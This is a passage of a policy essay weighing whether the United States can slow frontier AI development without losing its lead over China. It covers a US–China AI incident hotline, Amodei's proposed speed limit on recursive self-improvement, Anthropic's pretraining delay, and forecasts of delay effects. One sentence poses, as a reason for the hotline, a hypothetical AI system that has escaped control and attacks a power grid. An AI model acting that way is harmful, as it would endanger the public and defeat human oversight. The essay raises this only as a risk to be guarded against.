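Twelve days after that exchange, the White House announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their Washington summit to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The next meeting of the dialogue would take place by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

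A hotline helps when a government does not know whether an attack on its power grid comes from a hostile army or from an AI system that has escaped control. It does not slow development, and even a country developing AI as fast as it can has a reason to want one. Observers can therefore learn little from a hotline agreement about whether either government is willing to slow down.

At the start of October, less than a week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. The Star reported that he also announced a voluntary accord on AI risks, signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. Amodei says the accord recommended industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed. The administration therefore moved some way towards the first part of his plan while rejecting the reasoning behind the third. A voluntary accord can spread good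 practice, but a company that expects AGI within two years has a strong incentive to leave if a competitor pulls ahead.

The American and Chinese governments met again in Shenzhen in November, but they did not agree to slow AI development. On 1 December Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was still urging the American government to negotiate such a deal.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a wider requirement to keep capability from advancing faster than safety. Under the speed limit, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. Amodei still opposed a pause because he wanted to secure AI's benefits and keep authoritarian states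 from building it first.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on that post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

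The AI Futures Project was less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports its model's predictions for the delay and the waiting periods.

| Measure | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
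| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |

The second row assumes the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. The third assumes it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland warns that these estimates are very uncertain and thinks the first is slightly too low.

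A six-week delay to a training run can cost Anthropic sales by making its next model late, yet have almost no effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The company's researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the training run should start from a better position. A waiting period delays dangerous AI more because it interrupts the process by which each model helps build the next.

Safety advocates also objected to the whole plan. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to reach an international agreement. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s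 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate and objects that a company trying to lead by example also speeds up its competitors. Both critics rely on the AGI rationale's short timeline but doubt its premise that developers can keep control. Mowshowitz nevertheless agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

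### Whether a lead gives room to slow down

Suppose that, at full speed, China would reach a dangerous level of capability some months after the United States. American developers can delay by that gap without being overtaken. They can delay for longer if Chinese laboratories depend partly on copying them, because an American delay then holds China back too. If $k$ is the share of each month's delay that passes on to China, the limit is

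$$\text{longest delay} = \frac{\text{gap}}{1-k}.$$

| Gap at full speed | No copying ($k = 0$) | A quarter passes on | Half passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 32 months | 48 months |

In his first essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. In his second, he wrote that the American lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his own figures, the present lead covers at most the low end of what he wants, unless Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American work. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure by 2028 would cover the full range, which explains why he asks for both chip controls and a slowdown. But the slowdown would use up the American lead, an uncomfortable result for someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. If Lifland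 is right that safety needs many years, only an agreement with China could provide them.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) makes the strongest case that the United States can slow down without losing its lead over China. Parrack argues that the lead in models matters less than the lead in computing power, which is about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The laboratory could therefore use about 29 percent of its compute to match the Chinese pace, which would keep the gap the same, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. A goal two years away at full speed would then take nearly four, which is much longer than the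 table allows.

The expected advantage has not yet appeared. If American research had been 1.9 times as fast for the past two years, the lead should have grown by nearly a year. Instead, Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier. Chinese developers may have kept up by copying, or compute may matter less than Parrack thinks. Parrack expects compute to matter more over the next few years as AI does more of the research, since laboratories can then use chips to run AI researchers. This forecast may well prove right, but it does not describe the past few years.

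Parrack also considers whether China might pool its compute. Four Chinese laboratories with 1 unit each would together have more than an American laboratory with 3.5. American companies could respond by pooling their own compute, but they might need the kind of antitrust permission that Sacks opposed.

Rushing can also cause delays. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by between weeks and months in 2026. Yet by November its newest model shared first place on Epoch AI's index. This is decent evidence that a leading company can lose a month or two and remain competitive. If more careful work prevents some of those setbacks, a modest slowdown might cause almost no overall delay.

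Anthropic's six-week delay is weaker evidence. It shows that a company near the front will voluntarily give up some time, even just after selling shares to the public. But the delay was short, research continued throughout, and the effects on sales will not be visible until 2027. No country slowed down that autumn, so the events do not show whether the United States could hold back for a year and stay ahead, or whether it would use the time well. Parrack's point about security matters here because a lead that spies can quickly steal leaves no room to slow down, and protecting it takes time.

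### Whether seeking a lead makes China less willing to co-operate

The Cairo Review traces American chip controls partly to a belief that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins. A government that hears its rival say this has good reason to distrust a proposal to slow down. Bauschard raises a more dangerous possibility, that if Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, they might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before that happened.

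If the United States and China slow AI development by the same proportion, China will stay behind. Amodei is asking China to accept that and to lose access to chips, in return for a lower risk of catastrophe, which would benefit the United States too. China might still prefer such a deal to a race in which AI-driven research puts the United States further ahead each month. But it would probably ask for something more, such as access to chips, a share in the benefits or limits on military use.

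The commerce ministry's angry reply fits the view that American efforts to gain a lead discourage China from co-operating. China's agreement to a hotline less than two weeks later, while American chip controls were still in force, counts against the strongest version of that view. However, the hotline required very little of China. China did not have to accept inspectors, limit its training runs or give up hope of catching up, and it might refuse all three while the controls remain.

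Washington never offered China a deal to slow down, and the public refusal in October came from Trump, so China's attitude alone cannot explain why the two countries did not make one. A better test would be for the United States to offer mutual limits, first with the chip controls in place and then with some relief from them. If China rejected the first offer and accepted the second, the controls would be the obstacle. If it rejected both, supporters of a larger lead would have better grounds for saying that China would not reciprocate American restraint.
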